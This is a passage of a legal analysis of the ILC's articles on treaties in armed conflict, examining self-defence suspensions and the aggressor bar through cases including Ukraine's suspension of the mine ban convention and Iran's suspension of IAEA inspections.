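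How much this helps the victim depends on the obligation. An aggressor can refuse one country's post, but if it exceeds a limit on armies, it does so towards every party. In the earlier example, ten states limited their armies to 100,000 soldiers each. If one of them attacks another, the victim can suspend the limit towards all nine and recruit 50,000 more soldiers. Article 72 releases the attacker only towards the victim, so its obligation to the other eight still limits its army to 100,000. The attacker gains nothing in practice from its release, and the victim gets the advantage that Article 14 was meant to give it. A bilateral limit does not protect the victim in this way, because the attacker has no obligations to other parties under it.

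The attacker would then probably try to suspend the limit towards the eight neutral states as well. Article 15 refers to "a treaty" without restriction, which suggests that the bar covers obligations to neutral states. Caflisch's introductory note suggests a narrower rule, since it describes the purpose as stopping an aggressor from cancelling its obligations "towards the State victim". The article's wording should prevail. An aggressor can use soldiers recruited in breach of a duty to a neutral country just as effectively against the victim, so a bar that protected only the victim's rights would be easy to evade. If the Council makes no finding, the attacker's notice falls under Article 6, where the number of states at peace counts in favour of keeping the limit.

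If the attacker exceeds the limit anyway, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets any of the eight states suspend the treaty for itself, provided that the breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of a limit on armies may well do. Article 15 does not bar them from doing so, since they have committed no aggression. A neighbour that fears it will be attacked next may prefer enlarging its own army to relying on an unenforced claim against the attacker.

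## Who decides when both sides claim self-defence

On 6 July 2010, the day after Lucius Caflisch presented the two rules, Shinya Murase told the International Law Commission that he was not fully convinced it needed to deal with self-defence and aggression in a text on treaties. He said that in theory only one side in a war has a legitimate claim of self-defence, but in practice it is often very difficult to tell which one. He gave the example of the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, in which both governments claimed self-defence and the Security Council did not decide between them. He feared that such a case would cause confusion, or even abuse, when states applied Article 14.

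The history of that war supports him. On 17 September 1980 Iraq repudiated the 1975 treaty that fixed its border with Iran along the Shatt al-Arab river, accusing Iran of having broken the treaty. Five days later Iraq invaded. It blamed earlier Iranian shelling, and in December its foreign minister argued that the attack had been preventive. Had Article 15 existed then, it might not have covered the repudiation, because Iraq dropped the treaty before the full-scale war began. By July 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory and sent its own army into Iraq, and from then on Iraq had a much better claim to be defending itself. A right to suspend treaties in self-defence could therefore have passed from Iran to Iraq during the war.

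Murase proposed replacing the self-defence rule with a saving clause, which leaves some other body of law unaffected. He suggested two models, the draft article on Security Council decisions and Article 59 of the ILC's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which leaves the whole UN Charter unaffected. He accepted that the ILC might prefer to keep the rule, since the 2001 articles also had a provision on self-defence. In that case, he wanted the commentary to explain why states should apply the rule prudently.

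Under Murase's clause, someone would still have had to decide who attacked whom, because a victim that stopped performing a treaty would have had to rely on Article 21 of the 2001 articles, which also excuses only lawful self-defence. The clause would, however, have made a false claim of self-defence less useful. Under Article 14, an attacker can send a notice that appears to suspend the treaty for both sides. Under Murase's clause, the treaty would have stayed in operation, and a state that stopped performing it would have been in breach unless it could prove its excuse. But genuine victims would have lost a clear right to suspend.

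Caflisch had answered this kind of objection on 5 July. One government wanted the project confined to the law of treaties, and he replied that treaties and the use of force were inseparable here. The debate ended on 8 July, according to the ILC's online guide, and in May 2011 the ILC adopted the final text with both rules in it. Article 14 now stands in the same part of the text as the saving clauses, but it still grants a right, and it does not name anyone to decide whether a state has that right.

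### Rival claims in recent wars

States' self-defence reports under Article 51 do not need the Security Council's approval. The Council circulates them to its members and normally does not rule on them. Two enemies can therefore both report self-defence, and the Council may never rule on either claim.

On 24 February 2022 Russia reported its invasion of Ukraine to the Council under Article 51 by sending the speech in which President Putin announced it. The speech referred to agreements with Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. Ukraine also invoked Article 51, for its resistance. A court would find this case easy to decide, because only a state can ask others to join in its defence, and almost no government regarded the two regions as states.

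Israel struck first in its June 2025 war with Iran, saying that it had to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon. Iran invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter for its missile attacks on Israel. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, the United States wrote to the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. If Israel had no right of self-defence on 13 June, the United States could not have joined in exercising it. Lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack still disagree about whether an attack by Iran was imminent. Days after the ceasefire, Iran suspended its cooperation with nuclear inspectors.

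Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 over their disputed border. Each told the Council that the other had fired first and that its own troops were acting in self-defence. The shooting began near an old temple on the frontier where both armies had posted soldiers, and outsiders had little evidence beyond the two armies' accounts. Murase had this kind of case in mind. There may have been no right of self-defence at the start, because an exchange of fire between patrols may be too minor to count as an armed attack.

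A government may also suspend a treaty without justifying the suspension as self-defence. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan "in abeyance", citing Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism. When India carried out air strikes two weeks later, it claimed a right to respond to and pre-empt such attacks, while Pakistan invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter. Because India's announcement came before the strikes, neither Article 14 nor Article 15 fits it well.

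### Before a determination

The bar on aggressor benefit leaves a "limbo" before the Security Council makes a finding. This period is easiest to manage if the permission to act in the International Law Commission's commentary is read as provisional. On that reading, the accused state may act under the ordinary rules at its own legal risk, and a later finding of aggression makes its notice void from the start. The reading is reasonable because states take the same risk whenever they rely on a disputed right, though it gives the accused state less than the commentary seems to promise.

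Under one passage, a state that its victim calls an aggressor loses its claim from the moment of the aggression. Read literally, this would let a government block its enemy's treaty rights just by accusing it, and if each side accused the other, neither could leave a treaty to its own benefit. That reading is simpler and might appeal to anyone who wants treaties to survive wars, but Caflisch had told the ILC that the characterization depended on the Council. The passage also refers to the moment of the aggression, which implies that an aggression has actually happened.

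The provisional reading works less well when the Council never makes a finding. If the accused state did commit aggression, its notice is still invalid in law, but no one with authority has established the aggression, so in practice the treaty stays suspended. Other parties have to decide for themselves whether to treat it as suspended, and they may decide differently. A neutral state could keep performing the treaty towards one side while its neighbour regards it as suspended.

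Article 14 has no interim rule comparable to the one for Article 15. Whether a state is exercising self-defence in accordance with the Charter does not depend on what the Council has found. The table shows what each side may do when state A suspends a treaty in self-defence and state B denies having attacked. A's claim is sound if B committed aggression and the obligation actually hinders A's defence. It is unsound if A committed the aggression.

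| | The Council finds the attacker to be an aggressor | The Council makes no finding |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim is sound | A may suspend the obligation. B may not end, leave or suspend the treaty to its own benefit, and any earlier notice to that effect is void. | A may suspend the obligation but cannot point to a finding that supports it. B may act under Articles 3 to 7 at its own risk. |
| A's claim is unsound | A's suspension was never valid under Article 14, and A may not leave the treaty to its own benefit. B may suspend what hinders its own defence. | A has no right under Article 14 but may act under Articles 3 to 7 at its own risk. B may suspend what hinders its own defence but cannot point to a finding that supports it. |

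The two situations in the right-hand column look the same to a foreign ministry in a third country, because each involves two notices, two letters to the Council and a treaty that neither side is performing. The table leaves out the case in which both sides have broken the law, for example because A repelled a real attack and then seized B's coast. A would lose its right to suspend from that point, but B would gain one only if it showed that it was now resisting an armed attack.

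### The Security Council

Murase also told the International Law Commission that the Security Council had never used the term "aggression" and had referred instead to a "threat to the peace" or "breach of the peace".

The UN Security Council has condemned acts of aggression at least three times. In resolution 387 of March 1976 it condemned "South Africa's aggression" against Angola. In resolution 568 of June 1985 it condemned a South African raid on Botswana's capital, Gaborone, as an act of aggression. In resolution 573 of October 1985 it condemned Israel's "armed aggression" against Tunisia, the bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters near Tunis. Israel had defended the raid as a response to attacks on its citizens. The Council rejected that defence by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

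Murase may have meant that the Council had never formally determined, citing Article 39 of the Charter, that a state had committed an act of aggression. That narrower claim is easier to defend, and a lawyer for the condemned state could use it to argue that a condemnation is political language and does not trigger the bar in Article 15. The argument is weak when the Council has named the state and called its attack aggression, because the commentary requires the Council to determine that the state is an aggressor but does not prescribe any wording.

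In some large wars, the Security Council has stopped short of finding aggression. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council found a breach of the peace and demanded withdrawal, but it did not call the invasion aggression. Six days after Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the Council called on both countries to stop using force and did not ask Iraq to withdraw. In 1987 it found a breach of the peace "as between Iran and Iraq", without saying which was responsible. Neither country could use that finding to invoke Article 15 against the other.

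The veto explains much of this caution. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, which contains Article 39. A permanent member can therefore veto a finding that it is an aggressor. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its aggression and had the votes of eleven members. In February 2025 the Council did adopt a resolution, calling for a swift end to the war without saying who had started it.

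South Africa and Israel had no veto, and in the three cases above no permanent member used its veto for them. The bar in Article 15 therefore works against small and medium-sized states that have lost, at least temporarily, the protection of a permanent member. It cannot work against the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France unless that state fails to vote against the finding. If two permanent members were at war, each could block a finding against itself.

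### The General Assembly

After Russia's veto, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore "in the strongest terms" Russia's aggression against Ukraine. In February 1951 it had similarly found that the government in Beijing had engaged in aggression in Korea.

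Article 15 gives some support to the view that such a resolution is enough. It refers to a state "committing aggression within the meaning of the Charter" and of resolution 3314, the Assembly's own definition, and does not mention a Council determination. The ICJ also advised in 1962 that the Council's responsibility for peace and security was primary but not exclusive.

The commentary, however, leaves the finding of aggression to the Security Council. General Assembly resolutions on peace and security are usually recommendations, and under the definition of aggression, the Council decides whether a first use of force qualifies. Governments also vote in the Assembly for reasons such as trade and alliances, and it would be odd if a shift in those interests decided whether a notice under a treaty was valid.

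Caflisch supported the Council's role by pointing to the Rome Statute, whose provisions on aggression, he said, applied only if the Council had determined that aggression had occurred. That was already out of date, because on 11 June 2010, less than a month before he spoke, states had agreed that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court could go ahead with an investigation if the Council made no determination within six months. Under this procedure, the judges have to authorize the investigation, and the court cannot try nationals of states outside the Statute. Even so, governments had accepted that a court could find aggression when the Council had not.

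The 2022 resolution therefore probably cannot void a Russian treaty notice by itself. But if a judge had jurisdiction over such a notice, the 141 votes for a resolution that used the word "aggression" would be strong evidence that Russia was the aggressor, and the judge would not need to wait for the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The other parties to the treaty could also cite the resolution when objecting to the notice under Article 9.

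### Judges and arbitrators

A court can usually examine evidence more thoroughly than either political body, but only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance after the Court agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for rebels and the mining of its ports. Thailand refused to take its border dispute with Cambodia to the Court in 2025.

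In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that a continuing armed conflict was a matter for the Security Council, not the Court. The Court disagreed and held that both bodies could deal with the same events. The United States stopped taking part, and in June 1986 the Court rejected its claim of collective self-defence. Nicaragua then asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

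*Oil Platforms*, which concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms, is more directly useful for disputes over treaties because Iran could sue only under the 1955 treaty. In his separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2003), Judge François Rigaux noted that the United States invoked its "inherent right of self-defence" just after the attacks and later, above all in court, turned to a security exception in the treaty. In his view, the Court had to test the attacks against both the exception and the general law on the use of force. Other judges thought the Court had exceeded its jurisdiction.

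The objection would be weaker in a case about suspension. If a party claims to have suspended a treaty under Article 14, a court with jurisdiction over the treaty's application must decide whether the party was defending itself in order to decide whether the treaty was in operation. The Court also put the burden of proof on the United States. It found the evidence of an Iranian missile attack on a tanker insufficient, and it described the evidence that Iran had mined an American warship as highly suggestive but not conclusive. A government that suspends a treaty in self-defence should expect to bear the same burden, possibly years later and with evidence collected in the first days of a war.

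A state that suspends a treaty might argue that the treaty's dispute clause is suspended too. The ICJ rejected that argument in 1972, in a case between India and Pakistan about overflights. It reasoned that a state cannot escape a jurisdiction clause simply by announcing that it has suspended the treaty, because one purpose of such clauses is to let a judge test the suspension. In June 2025, about two months after India announced that it was putting the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, arbitrators hearing a case under that treaty likewise held that India's decision did not end their authority. Their ruling concerned only their competence, and India refused to recognize it.

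*Congo v. Uganda* (2005) came closest to a judicial finding of aggression. Uganda had sent thousands of troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found that the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congolese government, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against it. The Court called Uganda's intervention a grave violation of the ban on force but did not call it aggression, though Congo had asked it to. Judge Bruno Simma objected that Uganda's invasion deserved that name if any military activity to come before the Court did.

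Murase rightly said in 2010 that the Court avoided the word "aggression" even where it could have used it. If Uganda had suspended a treaty with Congo under Article 14, the 2005 judgment would have shown that it had no right to do so. But if Uganda had relied on Article 6 and Congo had invoked the bar on aggressor benefit, a judge in a second case would have had to decide whether a grave violation of the ban on force was also aggression. Congo would probably have won that case.

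The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war of 1998 to 2000, rejected Eritrea's claim of self-defence. Eritrea had attacked the disputed town of Badme in May 1998 and argued that it was recovering its own land. In December 2005 the Commission held that the attack was unlawful because a state may not invoke self-defence to settle a border dispute. A separate boundary commission had by then ruled that Badme was Eritrean. On those findings, Eritrea had no right to suspend a treaty under Article 14 when it attacked, even though the town was its territory.

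### How long a finding takes

The table gives the time between the start of each use of force and the first clear finding about it. Of these findings, only the Council's resolutions are determinations in the sense of the commentary on Article 15.

| Use of force | Who made the finding, and what it was | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's raid on Tunis, 1985 | Security Council: armed aggression | 3 days |
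| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | General Assembly: aggression | 6 days |
| South Africa's raid on Gaborone, 1985 | Security Council: act of aggression | 7 days |
| South Africa's invasion of Angola, 1975 | Security Council: aggression | More than 5 months |
| American support for rebels in Nicaragua, from 1981 | ICJ: no collective self-defence | About 4½ years |
| Uganda's war in Congo, from 1998 | ICJ: no self-defence | 7 years 4 months |
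| Eritrea's attack on Ethiopia, 1998 | Claims Commission: no self-defence | 7 years 7 months |
| Iraq's invasion of Iran, 1980 | UN Secretary-General: Iraq responsible | 11 years 2 months |
| American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, from 1987 | ICJ: not justified | 16 years |

Claimants cause some of the delay themselves. Iran waited five years before suing over the oil platforms, and the case then took eleven more. Nicaragua got its judgment a little over two years after it filed, partly because the United States had withdrawn from the case. Even two years would be too slow for most treaty disputes, since a state under attack has to decide within days whether to keep performing the treaty.

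Courts can issue interim orders much faster than final judgments. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, less than three weeks after Ukraine had filed its case under the Genocide Convention. Such an order protects the parties' rights until the judgment but does not settle who was acting in self-defence. The Court never reached that question, because in February 2024 it held that Ukraine's claims about the use of force fell outside the Convention and therefore outside its jurisdiction. If a tribunal had jurisdiction over a suspended treaty, it could order both sides to keep performing part of it until the judgment. That may be more useful to the other parties than a ruling seven years later.

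When the Security Council demanded a ceasefire in the Iran-Iraq war in 1987, it also asked Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar to explore the idea of an impartial inquiry into responsibility for the conflict. He reported on 9 December 1991 that Iraq's attack of 22 September 1980 could not be justified under the UN Charter, and that earlier Iranian encroachments on Iraqi territory, even if there had been any, would not have excused it. He added that pursuing the inquiry further would serve no useful purpose.

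The report arrived more than three years after the ceasefire, when Iraq had been defeated in Kuwait and had little support left on the Council. The Council did not make a determination based on the report, or decide who was entitled to claim self-defence after Iran's army crossed the border in 1982. If Iran had suspended an extradition treaty with Iraq in October 1980, Iraq could have asked in 1988 for it to be resumed under Article 13, when nobody had yet established that Iran had been entitled to suspend it.

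## Two wartime suspensions: the mine ban in Ukraine and nuclear inspections in Iran

In the summer of 2025, two countries under attack stopped carrying out treaties on weapons. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Two weeks later, Ukraine suspended the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines. Both governments said they were defending their countries, but neither relied on Article 14.

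### From withdrawal to suspension in Ukraine

Parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Convention, undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. Ukraine became a party in 2006. Russia never joined, and its forces have laid such mines widely in Ukraine since 2022.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree putting into effect a decision to withdraw from the anti-personnel mine ban convention, according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky signs decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from anti-personnel mine ban convention* (2025). Withdrawing would have done Ukraine little good, because under Article 20 a withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice, but a state that is at war on that date remains bound until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia,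 Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, when they were at peace, so they could leave between December and February. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November, Estonia would have remained bound until that war ended.

The Ukrainian government therefore sent parliament a bill to suspend the convention instead. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, legal officers at Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describe what followed in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. On 15 July, 299 of the 334 members present voted for the bill, and the president signed it the same day. It took effect on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, the convention's depositary, on 18 July. He circulated the notice on 21 July, which is why accounts give different dates for the suspension.

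In a one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), Ukraine announced that it had decided to suspend the convention from 17 July "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention". It did not name an article, give a reason or mention self-defence.

In an explanatory note to the bill, translated by Zavorotko and Plotnikov, the government wrote that Ukraine shared the convention's principles and intended to comply again later, so withdrawal was not advisable. Suspension, it wrote, would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat of attack had passed. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that parliament suspended the convention until Russia's armed aggression completely stops. The government's end point could come much later, because the threat of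 a new attack could last for decades after a ceasefire.

### Why Ukraine did not rely on self-defence

On the day of the decree, Ukraine's foreign ministry came close to making the argument in Article 14. In a statement quoted in *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025), it said that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an asymmetric advantage and left Ukraine in an unjust situation that "restricts its right to self-defence as enshrined in Article 51". It also called its decision necessary and proportionate, which are terms from the law of self-defence.

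The July law used a different ground. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine 'Suspends' Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) quotes parliament as being "guided by the provisions of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention", which concerns a fundamental change of circumstances. The government did not say in its statement or notice why it preferred this ground, so any explanation is an inference.

The most obvious reason is that Article 62 is part of a treaty that binds Ukraine, while Article 14 is part of a text that states have only been invited to consult. A foreign ministry expecting objections would want the firmer authority. Article 62 also expressly allows suspension as an alternative to withdrawal.

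Another likely reason Ukraine did not invoke Article 14 is that doing so would have drawn attention to the weakest part of its case. A state may not use that article to suspend the Geneva Conventions, and Ukraine's critics regard the mine ban as a treaty of the same kind.

Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, made that objection before Ukraine passed its law. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), he accepted that Ukraine's claim of self-defence was "absolutely legitimate" but argued that the claim should not change Ukraine's obligations about how it fights. Lawyers have long separated the question of who may use force from the rules that bind both sides once fighting starts. Ukraine depends on that separation, because Russia also claims self-defence and Ukraine wants the world to hold Russia to the rules on prisoners and civilians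 regardless.

### A fundamental change of circumstances

Under Article 62, a state may suspend a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally since the treaty was concluded, in a way the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed.

Ukraine argued that when it joined the mine ban, it relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It also cited Russian leaders' alleged intention to destroy Ukrainians as a nation. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that war alone could not be a fundamental change of circumstances for a treaty written for war, and that Ukraine needs something more serious. They think the collapse of the security guarantees and the alleged genocide may qualify,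 but they leave the question open.

Hollis thinks the argument fails because the negotiators foresaw that war would tempt states to leave and wrote Article 20 to stop them. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic agree. Their *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025) concedes that Ukraine may not have imagined a war of this scale, but argues that Ukraine knew it might one day fight a war and accepted the ban anyway. *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention*, by the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, reaches the same conclusion.

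Robert Kolb, a professor at the University of Geneva, is the most sympathetic of the independent lawyers. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), he notes that Article 62 excludes only changes the parties actually foresaw, not all those they could have foreseen. They plainly foresaw war, but they may not have foreseen a long invasion by a neighbour outside the treaty that used the banned weapon freely. Ukraine may also have consented on the unspoken condition that it would never face such a disadvantage. Kolb still calls the application of Article 62 "quite uncertain".

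He adds that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. This is slightly too strong, because the European Court of Justice accepted one in *Racke*, as Zrilič notes. But Yugoslavia was breaking up as well as at war, and the break-up may have mattered more. Ukraine still exists, has the same government and is as able to perform the treaty as before.

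Ukraine's case seems weakest on the last condition in Article 62, which gets less attention in the debate. In 1973 the International Court of Justice held that the change must make performance essentially different from what the state originally undertook. Ukraine undertook not to lay anti-personnel mines, and the convention still requires the same thing, although Russia's invasion has made that promise far more burdensome to keep.

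Ukraine's conduct also complicates its case. Although Russia first attacked in 2014, Zavorotko and Plotnikov report that Ukraine's stock of anti-personnel mines fell from 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. This is evidence of good faith, as they present it, but under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows the facts can lose its right to suspend by acting as though the treaty continues. Ukraine would have to show that the full-scale invasion of 2022 was a new change, and then explain why it waited three more years to suspend.

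### Does war make the Vienna Convention irrelevant?

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic go further and argue that Article 62 does not apply in armed conflict at all. They cite Article 73, which leaves open the effects of hostilities on treaties, and a leading commentary that treats hostilities as an exception to Article 62.

Article 73 does not go that far, because it leaves the question open without ruling out any answer. Zrilič argues that although war alone does not satisfy Article 62, it can create circumstances that do. Article 18 of the 2011 articles also preserves the Article 62 ground, and the rule exists in customary law, which Article 73 does not affect.

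The argument could also help Ukraine. If the Vienna Convention did not govern the suspension, the customary law on war and treaties would, and Ukraine could then invoke the rule in Article 14. The critics would also lose some of their arguments, including those based on the Convention's Article 65 procedure, which the two organizations urged other states to use against Ukraine. They have better arguments in the text of the mine ban itself.

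That text does not mention suspension. Kolb reasons that a state with a right to withdraw also has the lesser right to suspend, but only on the same terms. On that reasoning, a suspension by Ukraine would not take effect until the war ended, which would make it useless. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines says it argued at the December meeting that suspension could amount to a reservation, which the convention prohibits. This argument is less convincing, because a reservation is a condition that a state attaches when it joins a treaty, and Ukraine had joined almost twenty years earlier.

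### The other parties' answer

The other parties reacted slowly. On 31 July the diplomat presiding over the convention's next meeting expressed "deep concern" but also referred to Ukraine's special circumstances and promised to clarify the legal position (Ichikawa 2025, *Statement by the 22MSP President*).

Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October and Norway on 20 October, just within the three-month period in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, counted from the day the UN told them about the notice. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine in November, and Colombia objected on 4 December. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) also records communications or statements from France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain, but does not describe them as objections. It records nothing from about 155 other parties.

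The objectors did not dispute that Ukraine was the victim. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines "in the strongest possible terms", in Kolb's translation, and then stated that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), the Swiss government had decided, two days before it objected, that the suspension was incompatible with international law.

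The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December. Campaigners pressed for an unambiguous rejection of Ukraine's suspension, and Mine Action Review, which monitors mine clearance, warned that tolerating it would endanger other disarmament treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. After negotiations that Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes as challenging, the meeting affirmed that the mine ban "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It called on Ukraine to engage further within the convention and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. The meeting also noted the five withdrawals with regret but accepted that those states had exercised a right.

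The decision carries weight as an interpretation of the treaty but is not a judgment. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had already argued that such a meeting could not rule on violations, and that Ukraine was unlikely to defer to a body that had done nothing for ten years while a non-member attacked a member. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement between the parties can settle what a treaty means, but Ukraine would have to be part of that agreement. Ukraine is not on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's list of participating states.

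In April 2026 Kolb still considered Ukraine bound by the convention. He also argued that, even if Article 62 applied, Ukraine could not suspend it with immediate effect, because both the Vienna Convention and customary law require Ukraine to involve the other parties first. Ukraine had told them four days after the suspension began.

### Article 14 and the mine ban

Ukraine easily meets the first condition of Article 14 because it is defending itself against an armed attack. Few governments other than Russia and its allies deny this.

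Incompatibility is harder to show. The foreign ministry complained of Russia's "asymmetric advantage", but a disadvantage amounts to incompatibility only on the loosest reading of the term. On the blocked-measure reading, Ukraine would have to show that anti-personnel mines would stop assaults that permitted weapons cannot, such as artillery, drones, anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier detonates remotely. It might well succeed in some places, because small groups of infantry now make many of Russia's attacks, often where Ukraine is short of soldiers. Zavorotko and Plotnikov also point to the Russian minefields that stalled Ukraine's own offensive.

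Even then, Ukraine could suspend only what hinders its defence. The convention also requires parties to clear mined land and help victims, and neither duty prevents Ukraine from fighting back, although clearance near the front may have to wait. Ukraine's notice suspended the entire convention, but its practice has been more selective, and it gave the December meeting an updated plan for clearing mines.

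The larger obstacle is the limit that the ILC drew from Articles 6 and 7, because treaties on the law of armed conflict come first on the list of treaties presumed to survive armed conflict. Kolb describes the mine ban as mainly a disarmament treaty and partly a humanitarian one, since its rule on use concerns the conduct of war. If that is right, Article 14 might let Ukraine make and store anti-personnel mines but not lay them. That would be of little use to soldiers at the front, and the other parties could argue that a state that may not use a weapon has no defensive need to produce it.

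Article 20 is a further problem because it governs how the treaty operates in armed conflict, and under Article 4 of the 2011 articles such provisions apply. Ukraine could answer that Article 20 deals with withdrawal, and that Article 14 is separate from the general rules in order to help a victim whom those rules would leave bound. That answer would have some force if the treaty merely failed to mention self-defence, but it has much less here because the states considered what a party at war might want to do and chose to hold it to the ban.

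Russia is not a party to the mine ban treaty, so Ukraine's suspension avoids the usual risk of freeing the attacker from its obligations too. But this also means that Ukraine owes its own obligations only to states that have not attacked it. The ILC accepted that a defender may suspend treaties with such states, and Ukraine could argue that the ban keeps it from using the weapon whoever the other parties are. Still, Article 14 is aimed mainly at aggressors that insist on their treaty rights, and Russia has none under this treaty.

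On balance, Article 14 does not justify what Ukraine did. At most, it supports a narrower suspension, limited to the bans on production and stockpiling. If Ukraine had relied on the article, it would also have had to resume performing the treaty when it stopped exercising self-defence, earlier than the date in the government's explanatory note.

### Iran shuts out the inspectors

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire began on 24 June. The next day Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran two days later.

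The inspections are based on two treaties. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement with the Agency sets out the details and remains in force for as long as Iran is a party to the NPT.

Like Ukraine, Iran did not base its suspension on self-defence, although it had invoked Article 51 for its missile attacks on Israel. Parliament cited the violation of Iran's sovereignty and the attacks on its nuclear facilities, and relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which concerns material breach. Before cooperation could resume, it required that Iran's sites and scientists be safe and that other states respect Iran's right to enrich uranium. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, would decide whether these conditions had been met.

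Article 60 is a poor basis for suspending inspections because it lets a party respond to a breach by another party to the same treaty. The only other party to the safeguards agreement is the Agency, which had not attacked Iran. Israel has never joined the NPT. The United States has, and Iran could argue that bombing its facilities violated the treaty's guarantee of peaceful nuclear energy. But Article 60 would then let Iran suspend the NPT only in its relations with the United States, which would not entitle it to turn away the Agency's inspectors.

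Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, answered that the safeguards agreement was still in force and that a national law could create duties within Iran but not for the Agency. His answer follows the standard rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention that a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Iran could have withdrawn from the NPT on three months' notice but chose to remain a party.

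The Agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors would normally verify such material about once a month. After the attack they could no longer say how much had survived or where it was. They returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor and later visited other undamaged sites, but not the three that American aircraft had bombed. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Iran turned against the arrangement after the UN's earlier sanctions came back into force later that month. On 20 November the Agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand prompt information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over.

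By the end of February 2026 the inspectors had gone more than eight months without verifying the highly enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that lasted until a ceasefire in April.

### Article 14 and inspections that could guide an attacker

Article 14 does not strictly cover the safeguards agreement, because the 2011 articles define a treaty as an agreement between states, though international organizations may also be parties. Iran would have to apply the rule by analogy, or use it to suspend the NPT duty to accept safeguards.

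Iran's best argument would concern the location of its uranium. During the war it had good reason to move the material before the next raid, and a report of the new location would have helped an attacker. The Agency has to protect confidential information, but its board receives the director general's reports, and the United States sits on the board. Iranian officials also accused the Agency of letting information reach Israel, which had killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, but Iran's argument does not depend on proving that accusation. A state hiding material from bombers may reasonably refuse to tell even an honest inspector where it is if the answer could leak.

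The argument is much weaker for everything else that Iran suspended. Other countries already knew where Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan were, and the visits to Bushehr suggest that Iran did not consider inspections there dangerous. Iran could also have reported how much enriched uranium it still had without saying where it was. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors and keep especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, where the Agency can examine it. Iran could have proposed similar protection for the uranium.

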